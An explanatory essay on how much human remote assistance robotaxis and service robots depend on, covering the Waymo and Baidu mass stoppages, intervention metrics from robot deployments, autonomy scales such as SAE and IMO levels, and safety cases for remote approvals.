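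In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain. He noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could waste time on cars that had no room to move. Waymo later told the city that it had created a triage system, which fits his suggestion but does not confirm it.

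Waymo also now alerts its staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it would not say how many people it had added.

### Other mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and that officials and company staff went out to the cars. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic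 passing on both sides.

The cause appears to have been technical. Police blamed a "system failure". Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car referred to a "network issue", and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the most likely cause. Four weeks later, Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had suspended new robotaxi licences, but did not identify the cause more precisely.

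In San Francisco, cars that still worked were held up at junctions because remote assistants were slow to answer. In Wuhan, the cars seem to have stopped first and needed help afterwards, so more remote assistants probably would not have prevented the stoppage. If the network had failed, the assistants could not have reached the cars at all. More phone staff would still have helped the passengers. A journalist quoted by ForkLog said one passenger took 30 minutes to reach customer service.

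Field crews would have been even harder to provide. If a crew takes half an hour to reach and move one car, 20 crews need two and a half hours to move 100 cars. A failure like this can be cleared quickly only if the cars can leave the traffic lane without outside help.

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. Here too, the cars failed together because they had been stuck in the same conditions. Remote helpers cannot recharge a battery, and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic jam.

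### Ways to shorten the queue

To compare remedies in the overloaded example, suppose the 25 extra requests a minute all concern dark signals in one district, while the other 50 come from the fleet's ordinary work.

| Remedy | Requests per minute | Assistants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 70 | The queue grows by 5 a minute |
| Cars ask about half as many dark signals | 62.5 | 70 | 26% wait, for 8 seconds on average |
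| One answer covers the whole district | About 50 | 70 | 0.5% wait |
| Urgent requests go first | 75 | 70 | The queue grows by 5 a minute, but urgent requests wait about a second |
| Reserve staff log in | 75 | 99 | 0.5% wait |
| Half the cars leave the district | 62.5 or slightly fewer | 70 | About the same as halving the questions |

Cutting unnecessary questions is the cheapest remedy, since it needs no extra staff and works equally well for a fleet of any size. Waymo's 7,000 crossings suggest that many of its confirmations were unnecessary. But before dropping these questions, the company needs evidence that the answers were nearly always "yes" and that the cars can recognise the exceptions. Otherwise, the queue would be shorter, but cars would make mistakes that assistants used to catch.

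A shared answer works because the cars' requests all concern the same thing. An assistant who marks a district as blacked out spares colleagues from answering hundreds of separate requests. However, a mistake in a shared answer also reaches hundreds of cars, so a second person should check it. The answer should cover only what the cars have in common. Every traffic light in the district may be dark, but each car still has to detect whether a cyclist is crossing or a police officer is directing traffic.

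Priority rules help because some delays do much more harm than others, though they do not normally reduce total waiting. Seventy assistants who take a minute per answer finish a request about every 0.9 seconds, so if ten requests a minute are urgent, an assistant can start on each one almost at once, even with 300 other cars in the queue. The other cars wait longer. Priority also shortens the queue when one car is blocking others. If five cars have asked for help because they are stuck behind a sixth, answering the sixth may settle all six requests.

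The company has to know which requests are urgent, but a car's software may not detect that the car is blocking a fire station. Maps can provide some of this information, and the emergency services can provide the rest if someone at the company answers their calls.

Reserve staff are the most obvious remedy and probably the most expensive. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the example, restoring the usual standard takes 29 more people, who would have little to do on most days. They could do other work near a terminal, but they would need regular practice and would have to start quickly. If they took 20 minutes to log in, 100 vehicles would be waiting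 by then, though the larger team could clear that backlog in about four minutes.

Staff can withdraw vehicles before they understand the problem, once they see that requests are rising faster than answers. Acting early keeps the queue much shorter. In the example, it would hold 25 cars after five minutes and 275 after 55 minutes, the time that passed in San Francisco between the surge and the suspension. An automatic rule could stop new trips in a district as soon as the average wait exceeded, say, 30 seconds. This would sometimes cancel rides unnecessarily, and people may badly need transport during a blackout.

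If the cars that leave all set off for the depot at once, they cross more dark junctions and may send a help request at each one. Parking nearby is better when there is room, and the operator can then bring the cars back a few at a time. For this to work, the company needs to know in advance where hundreds of cars could park and which depots have backup power.

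## Measuring dependence on people and showing it in autonomy levels

The number of helpers a fleet needs depends on how often its machines need help and how long the help takes each time. Published autonomy figures often cover only one of these, and a machine can look independent on one measure but quite dependent on another.

### Four measures and what they leave out

The *intervention rate* is the number of times people step in per hour, kilometre or task. The *mean time between interventions* is operating hours divided by the number of interventions, which is the inverse of the hourly rate. The *share of time without help* is the fraction of operating time in which a machine is neither receiving help nor waiting for it. *Human minutes per operating hour* measure the labour people put in.

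Suppose two hospital robots each work for 100 hours. Robot A sends 100 questions to a remote desk. Each question takes half a minute of a person's time and stops the robot for one minute. Robot B breaks down five times. Each breakdown takes 40 minutes of a technician's time and puts the robot out of service for two hours.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 1 per hour | 0.05 per hour |
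| Mean time between interventions | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Share of time without help | 98.3% | 90% |
| Human minutes per operating hour | 0.5 | 2 |

Robot B needs help one-twentieth as often as Robot A, but it takes four times as much labour and loses six times as much working time. If requests never overlapped, one person could support about 120 robots like A or 30 like B. A ward where nurses answered the robots' questions between other tasks might still prefer B, because an interruption disrupts a nurse's work for longer than the half-minute it lasts.

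None of the four measures shows what the help was for. A robotaxi's request to check whether a passenger has left a bag behind counts the same as a request to check whether a school bus has its signals on. It would be more useful to record whether, without an answer, the car would have solved the problem itself, stayed where it was, or done something dangerous. The count also depends on how a request is defined. If a fleet's cars send 100 requests, resolve 80 of them before anyone answers, and change their plans after an answer to 5 of the other 20, the company could truthfully report 100, 20 or 5 requests.

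The difficulty of the environment can change a rate even more. Carnegie Mellon's CoBot office robots sometimes lost track of their position and needed an operator to reset it. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that with the original positioning software, the robots averaged 8.61 km between resets on the sixth floor of their main building but 0.62 km on the fourth. On the fourth floor, most of what the sensors detected was furniture and other objects missing from the map.

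New software raised these distances to 9.48 km on the sixth floor and 4.42 km on the fourth. Comparing the new software on the fourth floor with the old software on the sixth would suggest that the old version was about twice as good, although the new one was better on both floors. Readers can make the same mistake when a company moves its cars to easier streets and reports a lower rate.

A percentage of distance also doesn't show how often people took over. Kunze and colleagues mention an early self-driving vehicle that covered 6,000 miles over six months, 98.2% of them autonomously. People drove the other 108 miles or so, which could have been one long stretch through a city or a thousand takeovers of about 170 metres each. A thousand short takeovers would require someone to watch the road all the time.

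### Robots whose operators published the data

STRANDS, a European research project, put robots to work in offices run by the security company G4S and in a care home for elderly people in Vienna. The robots checked whether fire doors were open, guided visitors and showed residents the day's menu. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for four deployments.

| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
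|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 20 d 19 h | 21 d | 27 d 8 h | 35 d 3 h |
| Separate runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Longest run | 7 d 3 h | 6 d 19 h | 15 d 6 h | 28 d |
| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |
| "Autonomy percentage" | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

The researchers called the length of a run *total system lifetime*. A run ended when the robot had a failure it could not recover from, or when an expert had to intervene without the robot having asked. An intervention counted as expert if the people who worked in the building could not easily do it.

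The *autonomy percentage* is the time a robot spent on its tasks divided by the time it was allowed to work, usually office hours. Hawes and colleagues added this measure because a robot that does nothing can easily run for a month. The name is misleading because a robot that scores 51% may have spent the other 49% of the time charging or with nothing scheduled, rather than getting help from people.

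The average run grew from 28 hours in 2014 to almost nine days in 2015, mainly because the researchers fixed software that had crashed or frozen. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software and four because of other faults, such as bad USB drivers, power cables or network connections. The seventh ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands.

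These figures leave out most of the help the robots received. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety switch cut the power to its wheels, and the robot had to ask a passer-by to push it clear. Hawes and colleagues count 177 successful recoveries of this kind in 2015, or one every eight and a half hours of running time. Running time included nights, so the pushes must have come closer together during the day. The robots also asked for help after some other navigation failures, once waiting and reversing had not worked.

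A run of nine days therefore meant nine days without help from an expert. This measure is reasonable where experts are scarce and passers-by are plentiful, as in an office. In an empty warehouse at night, the run could have ended the first time a bumper was pressed, because no passer-by would have been there to help.

*Sobi* (2021) uses similar measures for a later service robot. The robot spent 69% of an eight-hour working day on patrol. Supervisors intervened four times after failures, and the robot requested remote access nine times. If these events did not overlap, counting the requests as interventions would raise the total from four to 13. One of the robot's 28 attempts to dock at its charger failed, and this was the only problem that nobody could solve remotely.

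Four CoBots, deployed with the goal of covering a long distance, drove 1,006.1 km in 1,279.5 hours between 2011 and 2014. Operators reset the robots' positions 222 times, an average of once every 4.5 km or 5.8 hours. Almost 94% of the 3,199 trips needed no reset.

More than 80% of the resets came within the first half-kilometre, largely because the operator had entered the wrong starting position. Biswas and Veloso suspect that when a second reset was needed, the operator had often entered the wrong position again. Operator mistakes therefore accounted for much of the robots' apparent dependence on people.

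The 222 resets do not include help with lifts. In the two-week trial of one CoBot, the robot did 66 tasks involving a lift in just over nine hours. At that rate, it would need help with about 40 lift journeys for every reset. The count also leaves out charging, which the CoBots could not do themselves, and unusual events, such as when an office worker blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes. The robot stopped and emailed the researchers, who made the robots drive more slowly past that office to reduce the noise.

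Comparing STRANDS with the CoBots by hours and by kilometres gives opposite results. If each STRANDS run counts as ending in one intervention, the STRANDS robots went 58 hours between interventions and the CoBots under six. But the STRANDS robots covered only 2.7 km between interventions, against 4.5 km for the CoBots. The CoBots' hours include only trips, while the STRANDS hours also include time spent charging or standing in a reception area. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects had different aims.

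Planetary rovers raise the question of whether planning counts as help. Hawes and colleagues describe NASA's Opportunity rover as having been autonomous on Mars for over ten years, although engineers on Earth planned its work throughout. Perseverance would have averaged only about 22 metres between interventions if each of its daily plans counted as one. Calling every plan an intervention seems too strict, because the rover isn't in difficulty when it receives one. But planning takes people's time, so it should count towards human minutes per operating hour. Failures would need a separate count, sorted by cause and by whether the onboard software or engineers resolved them.

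### What robotaxi companies keep to themselves

In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven companies how often they used remote assistance, for example per vehicle-mile or per trip. It also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of the companies answered, according to the office's March report.

TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* says that Waymo and May Mobility called their remote assistance figures "confidential business information", while Tesla did not address the question in its reply. According to Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say*, Waymo claimed that improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help but gave no number. A fall in requests does not by itself prove that the cars have become more capable.

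The companies have a commercial reason for secrecy. A competitor that knew how often Waymo's cars requested help, and roughly how long each answer took, could estimate the company's labour costs and how mature its software was. The rate of requests alone could also mislead the public, since a car that requests help early would look worse than one that keeps driving when it should request help. Companies competing to publish the lowest rate would have an incentive to raise the threshold for requesting help.

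But these are mainly arguments against publishing a single number for each company every month. They don't rule out giving regulators the figures in confidence, or publishing them a year late and sorted by outcome. Markey's office argues that frequent assistance would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but that depends on the kind of help. A fleet could request help often and still be safe without it, or request it rarely but need it to avoid a crash.

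The office's question about altered plans was a sensible attempt to separate important help from routine confirmations, but it would miss some serious cases. On Oltorf Street in Austin, the assistant released a waiting car with a one-word answer and did not draw a new path, so a company might have recorded the session as leaving the plan unchanged.

California's disengagement reports contain counts for each company, but they do not measure how often cars need remote assistance. A disengagement occurs when the automated driving system (ADS) switches off, or a person switches it off, because of a failure or a safety concern. The ADS stays on during remote assistance, so a car could receive help 50 times a day without a disengagement. The reports were also designed for testing, and in 2020 they did not cover the commercial driverless services that now account for most robotaxi journeys.

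In a footnote to a letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office contrasts two very different figures for Waymo's disengagements. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020, a distance its fleet now covers in about a day. In 2021, an anonymous former remote operator reportedly said that he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day. Markey's office calls the discrepancy unexplained. Both figures could be correct if the operator used "disengage" loosely to mean any intervention. One anonymous account is weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars needed help, but it suggests that the official count measured something else.

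The reports are also a poor guide to driving quality. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, point out that a company can lower its rate by choosing easy routes, quiet hours or good weather. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. A safety driver who hesitated to take over would also lower the rate, but would make the test more dangerous.

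### How autonomy scales treat help

Engineers have proposed many scales of autonomy, partly because they want them for different purposes. The SAE levels, defined in the standard J3016, classify a driving system by the role it leaves to people. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. The level does not depend on how often the car requests advice, so a car that does so every ten minutes and one that does so once a year could both be Level 4. Gyagenda and Roth object that the levels cannot show differences in performance between vehicles at the same level. This is true, but SAE wrote J3016 to define roles, not to measure performance.

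A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It scores a system's independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its environment. This is an improvement on scoring independence alone, because a vacuum cleaner that runs unattended in one room would score high on independence but low on the other two.

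Averaging the scores removes this advantage. A machine that scores 9 for independence, 2 for mission and 1 for environment has the same average as one that scores 2, 5 and 5, though the second needs far more help. Gyagenda and Roth also complain that ALFUS does not describe missions and environments precisely enough for calculation.

Other researchers have tried to calculate autonomy from the amount of communication. In one formula that Gyagenda and Roth review, the score rises as the operator spends less of the mission in contact with the machine and as commands make up less of the message traffic. Contact time is a useful measure, close to human minutes per operating hour. Command size makes less sense as a measure, because the most important message may be a very short order to stop.

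These schemes are also unreliable when people apply them. In a test described by Gyagenda and Roth, only four of ten schemes could classify all six uncrewed aircraft, and only one did so unambiguously. Even that scheme did not distinguish an aircraft that could work unsupervised from one that a person flew entirely by remote control.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses four degrees of ship autonomy. The first is a crewed ship with some automated processes and decision support. The second is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, the third is remotely controlled with no seafarers aboard, and the fourth is a fully autonomous ship. The IMO devised these degrees to find out which of its rules would need to change, and for that purpose it matters whether anyone is aboard.

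As a measure of dependence, the scale for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) mixes two questions, what the software can do and whether a crew is aboard. Taking the crew off a remotely controlled ship moves it up a degree, although its software can do no more than before and nobody is left to free a jammed valve. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) argues that the operator's location should not be part of the definition of autonomy, because it only changes how quickly the operator can respond. This is right for decisions, but for repairs the operator's location often matters most.

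### Separating people from automation

Rødseth (2018), in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, treats the complexity of a ship's operations, its degree of automation and the presence of its operators as separate factors. Complexity is included because even a thermostat is fully autonomous in the sense that it keeps a room warm without help.

A short code describes operator presence, with L for people aboard and R for people in a remote centre. Each letter is followed by a number: 0 for nobody, 1 for someone on call, 2 for someone at the controls who may be attending to other things, and 3 for someone actively in control. An asterisk marks who is in charge. *L0R2\** is an empty ship whose remote operator may be watching several other ships. *L1\*R0* is a ship whose crew can be away from the bridge but must come when called. *Learning to Swim* describes a German project with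 a similar aim, a crewed ship whose bridge needs no watch for eight hours at a time.

Rødseth grades automation by how much it frees people from being at the controls. An older, widely cited scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels, based on whether the computer suggests an action, waits for approval, or acts and reports afterwards. Rødseth combines the first four of these ten levels into a single degree because they all need a person present the whole time.

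He also distinguishes *partial* from *constrained* autonomy. The software may be equally capable in both, but under constrained autonomy it has defined limits and can warn the operator before it reaches them. Under partial autonomy the operator can't safely leave, because they have to keep judging whether the software can still handle the task. A modest system that reliably detects its own limits can therefore save the operator more labour than a more capable one that doesn't.

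Rødseth and Wennersberg turn this into a test. Let *T*<sub>DL</sub> be the shortest time for which the automation can guarantee that it will not need a person, and *T*<sub>MR</sub> the longest time a person needs to understand the situation and take control. A process is autonomous, under the conditions at that moment, if

*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>.

By this definition, a system is either autonomous or not. The same autopilot is autonomous on an empty sea but only automatic among other ships, unless a radar can warn the operator early enough.

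The time a person has to respond to an obstacle depends heavily on the setting. *Who will be first* (Rødseth, 2022) gives a car a typical speed of 100 km/h and an obstacle detection range of 50 metres, and a ship 30 km/h and 6 km. At those speeds, the car would reach an obstacle at the edge of its range in 1.8 seconds and the ship in 12 minutes. Rødseth lists almost the same numbers, 2 seconds and 12 minutes, as crew reaction times, but they are better understood as the time available to react than as the time a person needs.

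Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator in a control centre could probably take over a ship in less than a minute. This estimate is uncertain because it is partly extrapolated from the driving experiment by Lu and colleagues, but it is well below 12 minutes. A crew asleep in their cabins might need 20 minutes, so the ship would have to detect obstacles at least 10 km away. If another ship were approaching at the same speed, the distance would double to 20 km, without allowing any time for the manoeuvre itself. The car could not wait for either kind of operator, so its software has to deal with the obstacle alone.

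The test is clear, but it does not measure how often a ship needs help. A ship that gave 12 minutes' warning five times an hour would pass, even though its operator would have very little time for other work. Rødseth and Wennersberg do not regard eliminating help as the goal, at least for ships. They argue that if a company employs an operator anyway, it is usually cheaper to leave the harder situations to that person than to automate them all.

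### Levels based on time between interventions

Researchers at the University of Illinois and the company EarthSense based an autonomy scale for field robots, such as those that inspect crops, on how often people intervene. *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, a presentation by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, lists the levels and their typical times. Level 0 is full manual control and has no typical time.

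| Level | Role of the person | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the robot in sight | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Stays on site or nearby | 1 hour |
| 3 | Oversees many robots | 8 hours |
| 4 | Is not on site | 3 days |
| 5 | No longer has to develop the robot further | Not given |

A farmer can easily understand autonomy levels based on how much human help the robots need, and can use them to plan a working day. No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy* explains that at Level 2 one person would probably supervise only one or two robots, while at Level 4 the robots fetch new batteries and do minor repairs themselves. Level 5 instead depends on whether the robots learn from experience.

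In the published data, a robot's level depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. The STRANDS robots of 2015 would be at Level 4 if only failures that ended runs counted, but at Level 3 if pushes from passers-by counted too. The CoBots would be at Level 2 if judged on position resets, and would drop to Level 1 if lift journeys were included. Level 1 requires someone to keep the robot in sight, yet the CoBots drove around unaccompanied for years.

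A long interval between interventions also does not necessarily mean that the supervisor can leave. If a robot needs someone to press the emergency stop only once in three days, but within a second, that person has to watch it for all three days. Conversely, the robotaxis in the staffing example each made one request an hour, which would put them at Level 2, but one assistant could support over 40 of them because each answer took only a minute and the cars could wait. The scale would work better if it also included how long each intervention lasts and how soon it has to begin.

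### A profile instead of a level

Given these gaps, a short profile could replace the single level. It would state the environment, how long the system runs without help, the kind of help it needs, the required response time, and what happens if no help comes. Much of this is already in Rødseth's scheme, which sets a maximum time for the operator to respond before the ship begins a fallback. Here are the profiles for a Waymo robotaxi and for the STRANDS robots of 2015.

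| | Waymo robotaxi | STRANDS robot |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Public roads in mapped cities, with limits on weather and freeways | Mapped rooms and corridors with people about |
| Time without help | Not disclosed | About 8.5 hours between pushes, 9 days between failures that ended runs |
| Kind of help | Remote answers and suggested paths, recovery on the spot | A push from a passer-by, repairs by an expert |
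| Response time required | Not published, and much shorter in a traffic lane than at the kerb | Before the battery runs out, at most 12 hours |
| If no help comes | The car solves the problem, waits or pulls over, and may block the road | The robot repeats its request until its battery is flat |

The profile shows how urgently a stuck system needs help, which an autonomy level would hide. A stuck STRANDS robot is mostly a nuisance to its owner, who can deal with it later, while a stuck robotaxi can delay an ambulance within minutes. The robotaxi could therefore need help less often than the robot and still require many more people on standby.

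The blanks in the first column are also informative. A company can describe its car as Level 4 without revealing how often people help it, but in a profile the missing figure is obvious. Someone would still have to check the figures that companies do report. If "time without help" had no fixed definition, a company could leave out requests that lasted under ten seconds, just as the CoBots' count left out the lifts.

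Filling in the table also reveals two problems with its format. Both machines need more than one kind of help, each with its own frequency and deadline, so a complete profile would need several rows for each machine. Averages hide surges. Waymo's figure for time without help might have looked excellent on an ordinary day, but it would not have indicated the surge during the San Francisco blackout. The profile should therefore include the worst hour of the past year as well as the mean.

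A profile also needs operating data, which a new machine doesn't have. Its developers could estimate the profile, but only from tests in places and conditions they had chosen. Buyers could not always rank two machines by their profiles, because one may be better on response time and worse on frequency. A single number would allow a ranking but hide that trade-off.

### Why simple levels remain useful

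The Illinois researchers proposed their own scale, but they credit the SAE levels with helping engineers to define the scope of their work quickly, compare approaches and guide policy. Levels are also more useful to passengers than rates or a table of response times, because passengers need to know what they have to do. Someone in a Level 3 car has to be ready to drive when it issues an alert, while someone in a Level 4 car can go to sleep.

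Engineers can assign an autonomy level from the design, before the first journey, and legislators can attach duties to that level. Even critics of existing scales have kept levels in some form. *Levels of autonomy for ships* (Rødseth et al., 2022) arranges automation and human control in a matrix, then converts it into a set of levels that it presents as more practical, based on how companies are likely to organise crews on land and at sea.

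An autonomy level is a poor measure of independence because "Level 4" does not show how often a car requests help. A company could display the level to passengers and give the profile to regulators, city officials and fleet buyers, who have to plan for the help. The level would normally stay the same after a software update or a move to a snowier city, but the company would have to measure the profile again.

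## Designing and certifying the machine and its helpers as one system

A city can use a profile to plan for the help a machine needs, but the profile doesn't show whether the machine is safe. In most industries, an independent body decides whether a product is safe through certification, checking it against a written specification before anyone relies on it. This works well for a lift but badly for a machine that meets situations the specification doesn't cover and passes some of them to people the specification leaves out.

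### What a specification leaves out

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions that often lie behind certification: the hazards are finite in number, engineers can identify them all beforehand, and they stay the same while the system runs. A lift nearly meets all three, but a robotaxi that runs for years in a changing city meets none of them, and if its software keeps learning, its own behaviour changes as well.

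Specifications also include little about how operators should behave, because people assume that a trained pilot or driver will act professionally. When software takes over the operator's work, that behaviour becomes a missing requirement. Fisher and colleagues suggest identifying such requirements by looking at how authorities license people for the same job and listing the abilities that examiners take for granted. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and can recognise an ominous vibration without having felt it before. Driving examiners likewise don't check whether a candidate would look under the car after hitting someone, which the Cruise car failed to do in 2023.

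A specification must also state how much work the system has to do. An automated air traffic controller could prevent conflicts between aircraft by grounding them all. Similarly, a robotaxi that requested permission at every junction could satisfy a rule against entering junctions unsafely while leaving all the difficult judgements to its remote assistants.

Fisher and colleagues divide a machine's decisions into three layers: fast reactions, rules, and principles for situations where no rule applies or a rule has to be overridden. A failing drone, for example, should cross a forbidden boundary over empty land if the alternative is to crash in a town. In today's robotaxis, a person often makes the decisions that depend on principles. The car's rules normally forbid driving on the shoulder, so it prompts a person to decide whether the roadworks ahead justify an exception.

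Naval aviation shows how heavily existing approvals rely on human judgement. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, explains that when the US Navy clears an aircraft for flight, it certifies that the aircraft is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot. The pilot's qualification rests on trust, because a commanding officer has to vouch for their judgement in unplanned situations. Even the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, has an operator who is responsible for it. If it loses its link to the operator, it flies to a preplanned point and lands without evaluating the landing spot.

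Costello and colleagues examined test flights of a UH-1 helicopter whose software chose landing spots while a safety pilot watched. At Quantico, Virginia, the test team laid out obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during approaches. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings in six flights without violating the contract's requirements.

The helicopter then went to Twentynine Palms, a desert base in California, where Marines picked the landing zones. It made 46 more autonomous landings in 15 flights, including one in a dust cloud that the safety pilot considered a full "brownout". But the software treated small shrubs and tumbleweeds as obstacles, although the rotor would have blown many of them away. When Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, which is standard practice, the software treated the sandbags as an obstacle too and chose another spot. On another flight,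 the safety pilot had to land by hand to deliver water. Senior officers who qualify pilots agreed unanimously that the software did not meet their standard, and Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear it.

The software was a technology demonstration with deliberately wide safety margins, so this was a hard test. It failed because it could not always finish the job without a person. According to Costello and colleagues, none of its decisions would have been unsafe.

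If the Navy had let a remote helper tell the helicopter which bushes were harmless, the water would have arrived. But the helicopter's safety would then have depended partly on the helper, who could have caused a crash by mistaking a rock for a bush.

### Whether safety depends on help

Developers therefore have to either claim that the machine is safe without help, and that help only keeps the service running, or accept that some of their safety claims depend on help. In the second case, an assessor has to examine the helpers, their software, the network and the staffing along with the machine.

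Developers who claim that a machine is safe without help must show that the risk stays acceptable whether a helper's answer is missing, late or wrong. Wrong answers are easy to overlook, but in the Austin school-bus case the car waited safely until a helper answered incorrectly.

If safety depends on help, developers have to treat help as a component with a failure rate, like the brakes. They must show how quickly answers arrive in the busiest hour, how often those answers are wrong, how often the connection fails and how well the assistant's screen shows the scene. This takes more work, but relying on help can be reasonable for a slow vehicle on a simple route.

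Current guidance uses the term "remote assistance" for both arrangements. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, does not count it as a safety-critical function. Koopman explains in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation under this guidance. Frequent requests for help might then make a fleet too expensive to run, but they would not make it unsafe. The danger would come from a car that could not interpret its situation and did not request help.

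*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 7856, 2025) covers Level 4 shuttles that follow fixed routes at up to 32 km/h. In one of its scenarios, a shuttle is about to leave a bus bay, but its automated driving system lacks a clear enough view behind it. An assistant looks through additional cameras and advises that it is safe to start. In other scenarios, the assistant checks for crossing traffic or reads a traffic light.

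ISO classifies this as assistance because the shuttle still does the driving. But if the assistant overlooks a motorcyclist, the shuttle may have no other way to detect them, so safety depends on the assistant by design. The standard limits the risk by keeping the shuttle slow and, in most of these scenarios, stationary until the assistant answers. It also excludes turns across oncoming traffic, partly because they would overload the assistant.

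A system can move from one arrangement to the other without anyone deciding it should. If a company extends its service from quiet streets to freeways, a stopped car is in more danger, so a prompt answer becomes important for safety as well as for keeping to the timetable. Engineers may also compensate for a weak detector by having the car ask a person, then leave this temporary fix in place for years.

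The change is hardest to notice when assistants help without being asked. If they often spot hazards while dealing with other matters, the fleet's good record is partly due to their attention. A company that thought their help was only a convenience might then cut staff and unexpectedly worsen the record. After each change to the service, someone should work out what would happen if no assistants were available, and what would happen if they gave wrong answers.

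### A safety case for one question

A safety case sets out such claims. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

Suppose a car stops in front of an object and requests an assistant's permission to drive over it. The object is usually an empty bag, but it could be a sack of cement or a person under a blanket. Assume that each car makes one request of any kind per hour, and that 1% of requests are safety-relevant, meaning that the object would be dangerous to drive over. Assistants wrongly approve 2% of these requests, and the car rejects only half of the wrong approvals.

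| Claim | Assumed figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cars seldom need to ask about a dangerous object | 1% of one request an hour | Fleet logs, with later checks on what the objects were |
| Assistants seldom give a wrong "yes" | 2% | Recorded scenes with known answers, mixed into live work |
| The car rejects wrong answers | 50% | Wrong answers that testers send on a closed track |
| The car stays where it is until it has an answer | Always | Tests with a silent help desk and a broken connection |

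The rate of unsafe acceptances, in which the car acts on a dangerous "yes", is

1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001 per vehicle-hour,

or one per 10,000 vehicle-hours. The illustrative fleet runs 45,000 vehicle-hours a day, so it would have 4.5 unsafe acceptances a day. Many would do no harm, since an object may turn out to lie between the wheels, but a fleet with this record would soon injure someone.

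Halving any of the figures halves the result, so the best change is the one that can reduce a figure furthest.

| Change | Unsafe acceptances per day |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Cars recognise half of the dangerous objects without asking | 2.25 |
| Better images and training halve the assistants' errors | 2.25 |
| Cars reject 90% of wrong answers | 0.9 |
| A second assistant must also say "yes" | 0.09 |
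| No answer can permit a car to drive over an object | 0 |

Withdrawing the permission works best, because a wrong answer could then no longer cause this damage. But the car would have to go round the object or wait for a field crew, so it would block more lanes and sometimes take other risks. If the company wants to keep the permission, a second assistant seems by far the best safeguard. Reducing the number of questions about harmless bags would save labour but leave the 4.5 unchanged.

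The figure of 0.09 is probably too low. Multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each one applies to the cases left over from the step before. The 50%, for example, has to be the rejection rate for answers that assistants get wrong. A company is more likely to measure each figure in a separate test and multiply the averages, which assumes that the failures are independent. But the poor light that misleads an assistant also makes it harder for the car to notice the mistake.

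Suppose one dangerous object in ten is in poor light. Assistants are wrong about 11% of these, and the car fails to reject 95% of the wrong answers. In good light, the figures are 1% and 45%. The separate averages are still 2% and 50%, but the chance of an unsafe acceptance for each dangerous object is

0.1 × 0.11 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.45 ≈ 1.45%,

instead of 1%. The fleet asks about 450 dangerous objects a day, so it would have 6.5 unsafe acceptances. A second assistant who had the same error rates would reduce this to about 0.54 a day, six times the figure in the table. The reduction would be smaller still if both assistants tended to misread the same pictures.

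The 2% could also be an average over ordinary requests. People often miss things they rarely see, so assistants might be wrong about 10% of dangerous objects. The fleet would then have 22.5 unsafe acceptances a day, even if failures were independent. The assistants' overall error rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.1%, so a manager watching that rate would see almost no change.

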